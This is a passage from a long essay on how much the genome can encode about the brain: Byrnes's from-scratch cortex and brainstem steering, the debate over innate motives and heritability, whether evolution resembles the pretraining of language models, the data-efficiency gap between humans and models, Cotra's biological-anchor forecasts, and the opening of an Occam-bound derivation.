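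A tenth of the brain's volume could hold much more than a tenth of its innate information. Byrnes has guessed that the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode (informal program text) to describe, and that everything an adult likes or wants would take millions or billions. If each line takes 340 bits, like the one-line program in the first section, 5,000 lines take 1.7 million bits, less than 0.03% of the genome's capacity. The real total must be higher, because a line that begins "if a face is in view" requires a circuit that can detect faces, and genes have to specify that circuit too. Even a hundredfold increase would leave the total under 3% of the genome's capacity.

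Byrnes accepts that genes specify the cortex's learning rules, the large-scale wiring between its areas, and settings such as how fast each area learns and at what age. He would still call the cortex a from-scratch learner if it contained 50,000 different learning algorithms, though he doubts that it does. He thinks the strengths of its connections are random at the start. Similarly, a convolutional network's design makes some patterns much easier to learn than others, but with random weights the network can't recognise anything.

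The model also does not favour nurture over nature. It includes circuits that work at birth, and Byrnes points out that a from-scratch learner can acquire behaviour that most people would call innate. He imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but has no instructions for producing one. The bird could learn to produce the song by trial and error, and every bird of the species would end up with much the same song without copying it from anyone.

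Innate circuits can also change with experience. In mice, one connection grows stronger each time the animal wins a fight, which makes the animal more aggressive. Byrnes describes this connection as a counter with a single adjustable number. A learning algorithm may have millions of such numbers and usually works better with more. He thinks the brainstem and hypothalamus contain many such counters and little or no from-scratch learning.

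### The evidence that the cortex starts out untrained

If the cortex is useless at first, other parts of the brain must produce whatever newborns can do. Byrnes cites a 2023 review by Blumberg and Adolph, which found that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and gains control slowly over the first year and beyond. Individual experiments are harder to interpret. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, because flashing lights and bursts of music also make babies stick out their tongues. Older infants have had time to learn, since a three-month-old has already been awake for about four million seconds.

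The newborn evidence also changes what Zador's examples show. A colt that walks within hours of birth is a problem for Byrnes's view only if its cortex directs the walking. Byrnes complains that *A critique of pure learning* never considers that the cortex and brainstem might differ in how much they learn. A newborn could have a highly competent brainstem, as Zador's theory requires, and a cortex with no innate knowledge.

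Another argument is based on the similar structure of the cortex's areas, which handle vision, hearing, language and movement. Even the three-layered and six-layered kinds of cortex grade smoothly into each other. Byrnes infers that all the areas run variants of one learning algorithm and come to differ because they receive different inputs and training signals, since he can't see how else such similar tissue could do such different work. In principle, genes could instead set the weights separately for each area, because two networks with the same design can hold entirely different weights. That would take many more bits than building the same learner repeatedly, so the limits on the genome make Byrnes's reading more likely, but don't prove it.

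Byrnes's most specific argument concerns granule cells, tiny neurons that mix their inputs in a great many combinations. The cerebellum has about 50 billion of them. If each cell is connected at random to nearby signals, the genome can't specify in advance what a given cell's activity will mean, so the neurons that receive its output have to learn it. The genome's capacity is about an eighth of a bit per granule cell, and Byrnes finds it hard to imagine genes directing every connection. But a short genome can specify any number of connections if they are regular, as the wiring rules in the previous section show. Better evidence for random wiring is that genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in the corresponding cells.

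Byrnes relies most on his own experience. For years he has assumed that the cortex learns from scratch and tried to explain facts of psychology that way, and he says he keeps finding satisfying explanations. If the assumption were false, he might well have reached a dead end by now. But a flexible theory can also produce many satisfying explanations, and other people can't easily check how often it should have failed.

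The strongest contrary evidence comes from a commenter on the same essay. Animals whose eyelids have been kept shut since before they could see still have neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles, arranged in orderly maps. Byrnes answers that training may start before the eyes open. Waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the immature retina, and the cortex could learn from them as if they were images. This is plausible, but if genes arrange the waves so that the cortex learns about edges, the waves deliver innate information. The commenter makes a similar point with an extreme case, a learning rule whose first step sets every connection to its adult value. A brain with that rule would only nominally learn from scratch, because the rule would already specify its adult connections.

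### Why genes cannot point to a learned concept

Many human motives seem to concern things that nobody knows at birth. People fear death and care what their colleagues think of them, but "death" and "colleague" are learned concepts. In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that genes can't attach feelings to such concepts directly. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person's concept of death forms through learning, in neurons whose identity the genes cannot predict.
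2. To attach fear to it directly, genes would have to specify a circuit that connects to those neurons in advance, or one that searches the trained brain and finds them.
3. Without knowing where the neurons will be, genes cannot specify the connection, and a circuit that could search a trained brain for one concept is too complicated to have evolved.
4. Therefore genes cannot directly make people afraid at the thought of death.

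Turner applies the argument to many other thoughts, including those about family, status, power and whether someone is cheating. The argument does not apply to raw sensory signals, because they arrive at predictable places. Genes could connect the retina to a simple detector for cute faces and have that detector trigger a reward.

The first premise allows a concept to form in roughly the same place in different people. Byrnes accepts that the concept of death may lie in the same part of the temporal lobe in most people, perhaps even within the same millimetre. He doubts only that the same individual neurons hold it, since young children have no such concept and cultures understand death differently. Turner adds evidence from people born blind, whose brains divide up their functions very differently from those of sighted people. If compassion depended on a circuit wired to a fixed location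 for the concept of a person, people born blind should lack compassion, but they don't.

Premise 3 is the weakest, and Turner's estimates reflect this. He first put the chance that genes can detect several such thoughts at under 4%, raised it to 8% after talking to another researcher, and later lowered it to 3%. These estimates are judgements about what evolution could find, and nobody has shown that such a search circuit is impossible.

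Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objects to the whole argument. He says that genes never need to scan an adaptation to build it, because variants that build a slightly better spine or retina spread. If Turner were right, he argues, no complex organ could have evolved. Quintin Pope, who works with Turner, replied that their claim is about development rather than selection. Selection can favour a gene that makes people fear death, but that gene still needs some means of producing the fear in a growing brain. Pope's reply is convincing. Development puts the retina in the same place in everyone, so later-growing nerves can find it by chemical signals, whereas a concept learned at age five has no known chemical label.

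Turner's conclusion therefore rules out one mechanism but leaves indirect ones open. A commenter on his essay suggests that the genome reused control systems that are older than complex brains. Hunger, for example, is already a signal with a fixed origin in the body, so genes can make the brain learn whatever relieves it without any innate concept of food. Another commenter proposes that a simple innate circuit produces the first responses, and a learned circuit that matches them gradually takes over. Imprinting would be an example, since a young bird learns to follow the first thing that passes a crude test for "parent".

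### How a fear of spiders could develop

Byrnes develops the idea of a crude innate teacher in most detail in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). One of his examples is the fear of spiders. The superior colliculus, a visual centre in the brainstem, has its own input from the eyes and can work without the cortex. He suggests that it contains an innate detector for small things that skitter. The detector is poor by human standards, because it responds to centipedes and harmless spiders and misses a venomous spider that sits still. Its output triggers a reaction such as a racing heart and turns the eyes and attention towards the spider.

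A second component learns to predict that reaction. Byrnes calls it a short-term predictor and places it mostly in the amygdala and nearby regions. Its inputs come from the cortex, where some neurons have come to represent spiders. In its simplest form, the predictor adds up its inputs and corrects itself after each event:

p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + η (y − p) xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the activity of the i-th cortical input, wᵢ is the strength of its connection, p is the predicted reaction, y is the brainstem's actual reaction, and η is the learning rate. Suppose that η is 0.5, all connections start at zero, and a "spider" input is active (x = 1) when the brainstem reacts (y = 1). Its connection strength rises to 0.5 after the first encounter, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third. The genes only had to supply the detector, the reaction and a predictor with access to many cortical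 neurons, without specifying which neurons represent spiders.

The same cortical neurons become active when someone says that there is a spider behind you. The predictor then signals that a reaction is due, and in Byrnes's model this signal can set off the racing heart. A detector that responds only to certain moving shapes has thus produced a fear that can be triggered by words, cobwebs and a particular corner of the basement. The genome also controls when the predictor learns. Byrnes suggests that its learning rate drops to zero or nearly zero while a person is imagining or remembering. Otherwise, the predictor would unlearn the fear every time someone thought about spiders with none in sight.

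One objection, from a discussion that Byrnes reproduces, is that the fear should also attach to everything else in mind at the time, such as the corner, a companion or the fabric of one's sleeve. He answers that attention shifts about ten times a second and that the brainstem forces it onto the spider before the predictor updates, so fewer irrelevant neurons are active than one might think. The learning rule also weakens the sleeve's connection to fear, because the sleeve appears on many later days without a reaction and produces a negative error each time. This correction works only if the brainstem can overrule the predictor, since otherwise predicting fear at the sight of the sleeve would cause the fear reaction and preserve the connection.

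Attention to faces may develop in a similar way. Byrnes thinks that the brainstem forces newborns to look at faces, which gives the cortex plenty of material from which to learn what people look like. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in which a few crude innate detectors are enough to start a sequence of learning. The model detects events in which one object makes another move, and labels the likely mover as a hand. Since people tend to look towards their hands, it can then use hands, together with an innate face detector, to learn which way someone is looking. Gaze direction is in turn a useful guide to what a person is talking about.

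### Where the genome spends its bits

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who worked at DeepMind and now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, wrote the *Asterisk* essay and has done much to publicise Byrnes's model. He divides the design of a learning system into architecture, learning rule and training signals. AI researchers usually choose very simple training signals, such as the error in predicting the next token. Marblestone has argued since 2016 that evolution instead gave different parts of the brain many specialised signals, which switch on at different ages like lessons in a curriculum.

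In the interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel connect this view with the size of the genome. Marblestone notes that the code for an eight-layer language model is hardly longer than the code for a three-layer one, because it repeats the same instructions. For the same reason, a large cortex should need few genetic instructions. A rule about small dark things that skitter towards the body can't be reused in that way, so each such rule needs its own instructions. Patel adds that a reward function in a program may be only one line long, so even a thousand of them would fit easily into a small genome.

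The main evidence comes from counts of cell types. In a 2023 *Nature* study cited by Asterisk, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone's explanation is that innate circuits need special cell types, whose surface molecules let genes connect particular neurons without learning. A learning circuit can work with fewer types because experience determines the details of its connections.

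One would expect this if most of the genome's brain-related bits specified the Steering Subsystem, but the brainstem and hypothalamus also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which may require many cell types unrelated to reward. The number of cell types also doesn't measure how many bits are needed to specify them.

Fruit flies and songbirds provide more direct evidence that animals have several training signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, and each sends its signals to a different compartment of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learned associations. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to whether a note was closer to the tutor's song or further from it. These error signals stop when the bird sings to a mate. The bird has to learn the tutor's song, so the genome can't fully specify this reward. Genes may supply only the instructions to memorise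 a tutor's song, compare each attempt with it, and stop correcting when singing to a mate.

Social motives are the hardest test of this view. Marblestone imagines his embarrassment if Yann LeCun heard him misdescribe one of LeCun's theories on the podcast. Podcasts are too recent to have shaped human evolution, yet the thought produces shame. In Byrnes's model, predictors learn from cruder signs of friendliness or status, and there may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors for different innate reactions. Marblestone acknowledges that neither the anatomy nor the algorithms are fully worked out. The spider example has a definite sequence of steps, but nobody has yet identified the detectors and reactions that would teach a brain to care about an eminent scientist's opinion.

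### Heritability and the cortex

Miller's main criticism rests on heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with differences in their genes:

heritability = variance due to genetic differences ÷ total variance

A 2015 analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, found an average heritability of 0.49. Miller cites a heritability of about 40% for political values, and a rise in the heritability of intelligence from about 20% in infancy to 80% in adulthood. He uses these figures to criticize shard theory, Turner and Pope's account of human values, which adopts Byrnes's claim about the cortex. Miller asks why genes influence such abstract opinions, and why their influence grows with age, if people inherit only a few crude rewards and learn the rest.

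Heritability can't measure how much of a trait is innate. Genes build ten fingers in nearly everyone, and most exceptions are due to accidents, so the number of fingers has low heritability. Conversely, a political opinion can be heritable although no gene refers to politics. Byrnes's explanation is that people inherit slightly different rewards and, over the years, tend to find the ideas and ways of life that suit them. He imagines a child whose temperament would make authoritarian ideas attractive but who never hears any at home. She may adopt them as an adult, after meeting people who hold them. The heritability of such opinions would then rise with age, even though people learn them. Inherited differences in curiosity or in the speed of learning could have similar effects. Innate rewards can also change as the body matures, as they do at puberty.

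Miller also cites evidence about the cortex itself. Genes influence the pattern of connections among 39 cortical regions more than a shared upbringing does, and they affect the insulation of nerve fibres throughout the cortex. In maps of gene activity, more than 80% of genes are active in at least one of 190 brain structures. Byrnes already accepts that genes lay down the cortex's large-scale wiring and give its regions different properties, so these findings would refute the idea that the cortex starts out uniform, but not his view. He claims randomness for the fine connections within a region, which brain scans are too coarse to show. The 80% figure is even weaker evidence, because a gene active in a neuron may only be keeping the cell alive.

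These replies succeed, but they also make heritability almost useless as a test of the model, because rewards and learning rates that vary between people could account for practically any heritability estimate. Byrnes admits that he doesn't know what kind of innate reward would make someone sympathetic to authoritarianism, and his explanation of political opinions is incomplete until someone proposes one.

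### Observations that would tell the views apart

Experiments on newborn mammals could test the central claim. Byrnes's model implies that temporarily silencing a newborn's cortex would remove no useful behaviour except what the animal had learned in the womb. Zador's view allows the cortex to contribute innate skills but doesn't require it to. The experiment in which zebrafish larvae developed with silent brains can't decide between the two views, because fish do much of their visual processing in the counterpart of the superior colliculus, which, under both views, should work without practice. The equivalent experiment in a mammal would have to block the retinal waves as well. If the visual cortex then guided behaviour correctly as soon as the animal opened its eyes, it would not have learned from scratch.

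Comparing injuries to the innate detector early in life and in adulthood could test the account of fear. Early injury should prevent the broader fear from forming, except for fear learned through harm or from other people. Injury in adulthood should leave much of the broader fear in place, because the predictor can trigger the reaction without the detector. If early injury made no difference, the fear would have to come from another source.

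Comparing related species with different instincts is one way to locate the inherited information. Differences in burrowing style between species of deer mice, for example, must depend on genetic differences that change how the brain develops. Genetic differences that act mainly on the hypothalamus and brainstem would favour Byrnes and Marblestone's view, while differences that act on the fine wiring of the cortex and produce the right movements before any practice would favour a genome that encodes the skill more directly. Marblestone also suggests comparing how much of the genome distinguishes the many cell types of the Steering Subsystem with how much distinguishes the areas of the cortex. When Patel asked him how many DNA letters go into these circuits, he said he didn't know.

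## The view that evolution served humans as pretraining serves language models

According to Byrnes, people are born knowing almost nothing of what they will know as adults, and they learn it from a tiny amount of language by AI standards. Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood. Companies train the most advanced language models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly 50,000 to a million times as many.

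Other counts show a large gap too. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) estimates that an average college-aged person has encountered 350 million words. Children have heard at most about 30 to 40 million by age three, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026). *Baby Scale* (2026) gives a lower range for language models, 10¹² to 10¹³ words, but even a trillion words is nearly 3,000 times the college-aged person's total.

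One popular explanation is that evolution served as pretraining for humans. A newborn would then resemble a pretrained network more than a randomly initialized one, and it would be fairer to compare a child's 200 million words with the much smaller amount of data that a model needs after pretraining.

### The analogy at its strongest

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Buckman compares gradient descent to evolution, and learning inside a model's context to human learning, as in the bottom row of the earlier table. He starts from several differences between training a network and teaching a person. A network has separate phases of training and use, while a person learns all the time. Training a network on a new skill takes a large dataset, while a person may need only an explanation or a few examples. It can also wipe out the network's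 older skills, whereas human skills fade slowly.

These differences largely disappear if training corresponds to evolution. Evolution is also slow, consumes an enormous amount of experience and can lose old abilities. A finished model, like a person, takes in a stream of experience and can learn a new task from a few examples, using modest resources. Buckman adds a mathematical link between selection and gradients, discussed in a later section.

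Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, takes a similar view in the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Like Zador, he cites newborn animals, in his case zebras, as evidence of how much evolution builds in. He calls pretraining "crappy evolution" because engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can give a network a comparable starting point by training it to imitate documents from the internet.

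Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is more cautious in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He places pretraining somewhere between evolution and human learning, because language models start from random weights while a brain starts with its regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. He also places in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

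Samuel Knoche's essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) uses "pretraining" for a person's childhood as well. A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less experience to reach a given skill. Knoche argues that a teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours is adding one skill to two decades of seeing, moving and dealing with people. This is a good reply to anyone who compares driving lessons with the whole training of a self-driving car. It explains less of the gap in language, because Patel's 200 million words already include everything a person hears from birth. That gap must come from something useful that people inherit, data other than words, or a better way of learning.

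### What the genome has room for

A trillion weights at 16 bits each take up 1.6×10¹³ bits, about 2,500 times the raw capacity of the human genome. Patel puts the leading models at roughly five trillion parameters, which raises the ratio to 12,500. When he raised this difference in size as an objection with Karpathy, he gave the genome as three gigabytes, which is about four times too high. The correct figure makes his objection stronger. Karpathy agreed that DNA does not store the weights of a brain and suggested that it encodes learning algorithms, which do some of the learning after birth.

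Buckman mentions the same problem in a footnote and suggests that engineers may store more information in parameters than biology stores in DNA. One of his readers replies that parameter counts are misleading, because engineers connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next to suit their hardware, and the part of the network that matters may be much smaller.

The reply is partly persuasive, because Shuvaev and colleagues could compress some of their networks a great deal. But a language model stores vast numbers of separate facts, such as names and dates, which no short rule can generate. Evolution can't have stored pretrained weights of that kind, and it had no access to most of the facts anyway.

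Karpathy's own distinction between two effects of pretraining offers a better defence of the analogy. He thinks pretraining fills a network with knowledge and, separately, builds the circuits that let it reason and learn in context. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the circuits, which he calls the "cognitive core". If evolution supplied only a core, the genome would need to store far less. It could hold 400 million 16-bit weights if it held nothing else. Nobody has isolated such a core, so its size and the share of the training data that went into building it are unknown.

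Patel thinks evolution found good hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and loss functions, while the equivalent of training the weights still happens within each life. This view is the middle row of the earlier table and is close to what Byrnes and Marblestone believe. It also fits the genome's capacity much better. On this view, people can need less data because they inherit the design of a good learner, not the result of earlier training.

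Some designs of this kind make a large difference. Knoche gives the example of Agent57, a game-playing program with built-in rewards for novelty. It outscored the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in an Atari collection, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are so rare that many earlier programs learned almost nothing. Knoche thinks engineers may be able to rediscover simple drives such as curiosity, but expects drives closely tuned to one species' way of life to be harder.

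He doubts that evolution also found a much better rule for adjusting connections. Neuroscientists have proposed many learning rules that a brain could carry out, but on current evidence these don't perform as well as gradient descent in large networks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the brain's actual rule is unknown.

### Earlier experience and the senses

Knoche considers evolution only one of several causes of the gap, and says that citing it alone "just relocates the question". He gives most weight to what a learner already knows when it starts a task. In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues changed the graphics of a simple video game so that people could no longer recognise its objects, for example by replacing meaningful objects with plain blocks and hiding which surfaces a player could stand on. When the main visual cues were masked together, people took over 20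 minutes to finish, up from under 2. Most of these changes had little effect on a program that learned a smaller version of the game by trial and error, because it had never relied on such prior knowledge.

The experiment shows that how quickly people play the game depends heavily on prior knowledge, but it can't show how much of that knowledge came from genes, because the players were adults with years of experience of ladders, keys and falling.

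Much of this experience came through the senses, which a count of words omits. Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 57 times as much visual data as the text used to train a large language model. Knoche recalculates this for a twelve-year-old. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second, and he adds a fifth for the second eye:

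1.2×10⁷ bits per second × 2×10⁸ waking seconds ≈ 2.4×10¹⁵ bits

A corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information each, comes to 1.6×10¹⁴ bits. By this measure, the child has received about 15 times as much data as the model.

In a comment on the essay, however, Byrnes estimates that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual. People born blind, and those who are both deaf and blind, are still about as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that directly require the missing sense. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. Gwern makes a similar argument in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, but notes that people without sight or hearing often do much worse on tests of language.

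These cases are strong evidence that the volume of sensory data is not what makes people efficient learners. A small part of that data could still be enough, such as touch and the experience of acting on objects. Children can also ask questions and choose what to explore, which in theory could account for the whole gap. Gwern doubts this explanation because what children choose to look at doesn't seem especially informative.

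### Rehearsal, unused data and the size of the brain

A learner can also get more from the same experience through model-based reinforcement learning, in which it learns to predict how its surroundings will respond and then practises inside that internal model. Knoche's main example is EfficientZero V2, which played each of 26 Atari games for the equivalent of about two hours. Its average score was 2.43 times the human baseline, and it beat that baseline on 15 games. It did very badly on some games with rare rewards, scoring about 100 points on *Private Eye*, where the human baseline is about 70,000. Another system, Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the real game during training.

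Byrnes accepts that such methods are useful when real data are scarce, but thinks we can learn little about people from them. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and similar games, trained on some 40 million games against itself. He argues that this number would still matter if nearly all the games had taken place "in its head". A person replaying a memory also pays little attention to the world, so rehearsal takes the place of new experience. Another commenter asked whether unconscious rehearsal might run many times faster than real life. Byrnes replied that this was implausible but did not explain why. The speed matters because rehearsal at normal speed could not turn millions of words into trillions.

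Some of the gap exists because companies could usually collect new text more cheaply than they could learn more from the text they had. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens in 2020, so the gap has grown at least thirtyfold while the models have improved. According to Knoche, training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on four times as much text. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents related to those in its corpus. Adding these documents gave up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given. Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a network learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast after training on 160 million tokens of non-linguistic patterns from simple grid simulations. These gains are real but small compared with the 50,000-fold gap.

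Knoche's last major factor is the size of the brain. It has about 150 trillion synapses, or 15 times the rumoured parameter count of one of the largest language models, if a synapse is equivalent to a parameter. Larger models need less data to reach the same loss. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) described the relationship with a formula known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments.

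Patel uses the same formula against Knoche's explanation. Because the terms for size and data are added together, making a network larger can only remove the size term. The calculation has three steps:

1. When engineers divide a fixed amount of computation between N and D in the best way, the size term is β/α times the data term. With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, that is 0.82 times.
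2. An infinitely large network has no size term, so its data term can be 1.82 times as large for the same loss.
3. The amount of data can then fall by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

A model trained on more data than this optimum would gain more from added size. But size alone could explain a 50,000-fold gap only if the size term were about 20 times the data term. If the savings from size and from repeating text multiply, together they come to about 34-fold.

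Patel concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether". The formula does not quite establish this, because it compares networks at the same loss, which people never reach. Language models are already better than humans at predicting the next word, and they know far more facts than any person. Nobody has measured the more relevant quantity, which is how much text a model would need to match only what an educated adult can do. Byrnes concedes that a story in which the brain is an enormous language model "hangs together", but he rejects it because brains learn continually and have a very different structure.

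Vocabulary allows a fairer comparison because it measures the same skill in both. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* found that children learned words faster and faster as they received more language, while language models did not speed up, even when trained on speech addressed to children. If children's main advantage were knowledge inherited from evolution, one would expect it to show most clearly at the start. The acceleration suggests instead that children become better learners as they go, although genes may also time the brain's development to produce this effect.

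### New skills after pretraining

Patel's second objection is that, even if evolution accounted for all the data used in pretraining, a pretrained model needs far more help than an educated person to learn each new skill. A person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, but AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading criteria, including specialists in turning old documents into polished Word files. During reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might practise it once or twice.

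The usual reply is that these models learn quickly in context. Knoche points out that they can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once, or follow a new notation after one example. Amodei makes the same argument about models that can take in a million tokens at a time. When Patel asked why companies then build so many practice environments for particular programs, Amodei answered that Anthropic wants varied practice to produce general ability, as varied text did for earlier language models, and doesn't aim to teach every skill separately.

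In-context learning shows that a pretrained model can acquire some skills from very little data, as the analogy predicts. But if it worked as well as human learning for every skill, companies would have much less reason to spend billions of dollars a year on expert examples. Patel's evidence from job listings and spending is also limited, because it shows what companies buy to make models highly reliable for millions of users, which may be much more than a model needs to learn a skill at all.

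Driving is a useful test because the difference between human and machine experience is so large. Patel says a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a human driver, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance software. Knoche thinks the main reason for the difference is that the computer in the car is small. It can hold only a small network, which needs more data than a large one to reach the same level of skill. Tesla's computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion four-bit weights.

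Byrnes agrees that comparing a teenager's driving lessons with all of Waymo's data is unfair, since the teenager also has a lifetime of other experience. He proposes letting a machine spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading before it gets 30 hours of driving practice. He says no existing general learning algorithm could learn to drive this way. If one could, he argues, a company would surely have used it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

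In reply, Knoche gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could drive as well as a human after about two years of varied driving experience. He accepted that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, but doubted that the method would be easier, partly because the network would be too big for a car. Two years of driving is far more than 30 hours, so even his forecast leaves much of the difference unexplained.

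### Learning, maturation and evolution in language

Which human process pretraining resembles also matters in linguistics. Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little language to work out its grammar from examples alone, and must therefore have an innate "universal grammar". Some researchers now take the success of language models as a refutation, because the models learned grammar from text. In *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro reply that these researchers confuse learning, which depends entirely on experience, with evolution and with maturation, the development of an innate ability that experience triggers but does not determine.

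Proponents of this view classify the training of a language model as evolution. One of their examples is the Dutch phrase *dat is* ("that is"), which speakers can shorten to *das* in *dat is goed* ("that is good") but not in *ik weet wat dat is* ("I know what that is"). Nobody teaches children the difference. A language model may come to respect it too, but only after training on far more text than a person could read; GPT-3's training text would take a person about 2,855 years. On this view, such a model shows that a long optimisation can produce grammar, but not whether a child learns grammar or develops it through maturation.

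The conclusion is sound, but it doesn't depend on comparing training to evolution. A model that has read trillions of words isn't evidence that 30 million are enough. The analogy is also inconsistent in places. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro call a network's architecture its "digital genome", but if training is evolution, the genome should correspond to the weights that training produces. They also say that a model goes through more generations of selection than all life on Earth has. They count billions of updates in training, but bacteria dividing once a day for three billion years would go through about a trillion generations.

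Their account does predict that if training has given language models something like a universal grammar, the models should quickly learn a human language that was missing from their data, and struggle with an artificial one that breaks the rules all human languages share. If the prediction held, it would support the idea that pretraining can supply an inheritance for learning language, but it would not show that children have the same inheritance. Training networks on roughly as much language as a child hears, as in *Baby Scale*, tests more directly whether grammar can be learned from so little.

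### The genome and evolution as anchors for forecasts

In 2020 the analogy also served as a way to forecast AI. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" model, roughly one that could raise the world's economic growth from 3% to 30% a year. She worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on risks from AI. Her estimates assumed the algorithms of 2020 and used several biological quantities as reference points, or anchors. For most of them, she used a formula of this form:

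training computation = F × H × n

F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per second of its own experience. H is its horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change has improved the model. The number of such trials, n, grows with the number of parameters.

The genome anchor gives the model 7.5×10⁸ parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. The reasoning is that evolution searched through small genomes that build large brains, and engineers might be able to do the same. Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the human brain, and H between 1 and 32 years, comparable to a generation. With H at 5.5 years and one trial per parameter, the formula gives about 1.3×10³³ operations. Her median estimate was 3×10³³, and she gave this anchor a weight of 10%.

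Cotra doubted that engineers could soon design such a compact network, which would need millions of operations per parameter at each step instead of the usual 1 to 100. By the anchor's logic, a system that learned new video games as well as a person might have cost only about $2.25 million to train, yet nobody had built one. Models that have since become good at learning in context have vastly more than 750 million parameters. The anchor also mixes two rows of the earlier table, because it takes the number of weights from the genome, although most of what an adult brain knows comes from a lifetime of learning. Cotra preferred a looser reading, in which the genome's size only limits how many of the trials need to be years long.

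The evolution anchor assumes that engineers can do no better than natural selection, and counts the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second ≈ 10⁴¹ operations

The typical animal in this calculation is a tiny nematode worm. Cotra also gave this anchor a weight of 10%, though she expected engineers to improve on evolution, for example by using smaller populations and clearer measures of success. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, was already far more capable than the first animals with neurons. It had used about 10²³ operations, which is less than a second of evolution by this count.

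*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* later used the energy available to animals to estimate upper limits of 2×10⁴⁰ and 6×10⁴⁰. A fivefold correction matters little when some of the inputs are uncertain by many orders of magnitude. The anchor also omits the bodies and surroundings in which animal brains evolved, and simulating them could take far more computation than simulating the neurons.

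Cotra's overall forecast was the 2050s, which now looks too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander found that the main error was in the rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra expected to be about 30% a year but was actually closer to 200%. The choice of anchors mattered much less, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. Keeping only the anchor based on a human brain with a horizon of hours to days would have barely changed the result.

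Each anchor is far above the compute companies now use for pretraining. Patel's five trillion parameters and a corpus of 100 trillion tokens imply about 3×10²⁷ operations, at the usual six per parameter per token. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for six years, Cotra's 2020 figures would fall by a factor of about 700. The genome anchor would still be more than a thousand times higher than that pretraining run, and the evolution anchor tens of billions of times higher.

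## How much data a bit of prior knowledge saves

People may need less data than language models, which train on trillions of tokens, because they inherit part of what the models have to learn. The genome holds at most 6.4×10⁹ bits, so whether inheritance could explain much of this gap depends partly on how much data each inherited bit can replace. A learner with unlimited computing power would gain little from those bits, but a few hundred inherited bits may replace millions of examples for a learner that can't search through every possible explanation.

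### From description length to examples

Suppose that a learner has to find a rule that separates edible berries from poisonous ones. It sees m berries, picked independently and labelled correctly, and chooses a rule that fits them all. A bad rule might fit by luck, but the chance of this is limited:

1. Call a rule bad if it gets more than a fraction ε of new berries wrong. The chance that one bad rule fits all m examples is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm).
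2. At most 2^K rules have a description of K bits.
3. The chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). The chance that any bad rule of K bits fits all the examples is therefore less than 2^K × e^(−εm).
4. Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

ε = (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule of K bits that fits all m examples has an error rate of at most ε. This is the Occam bound, named after Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations.

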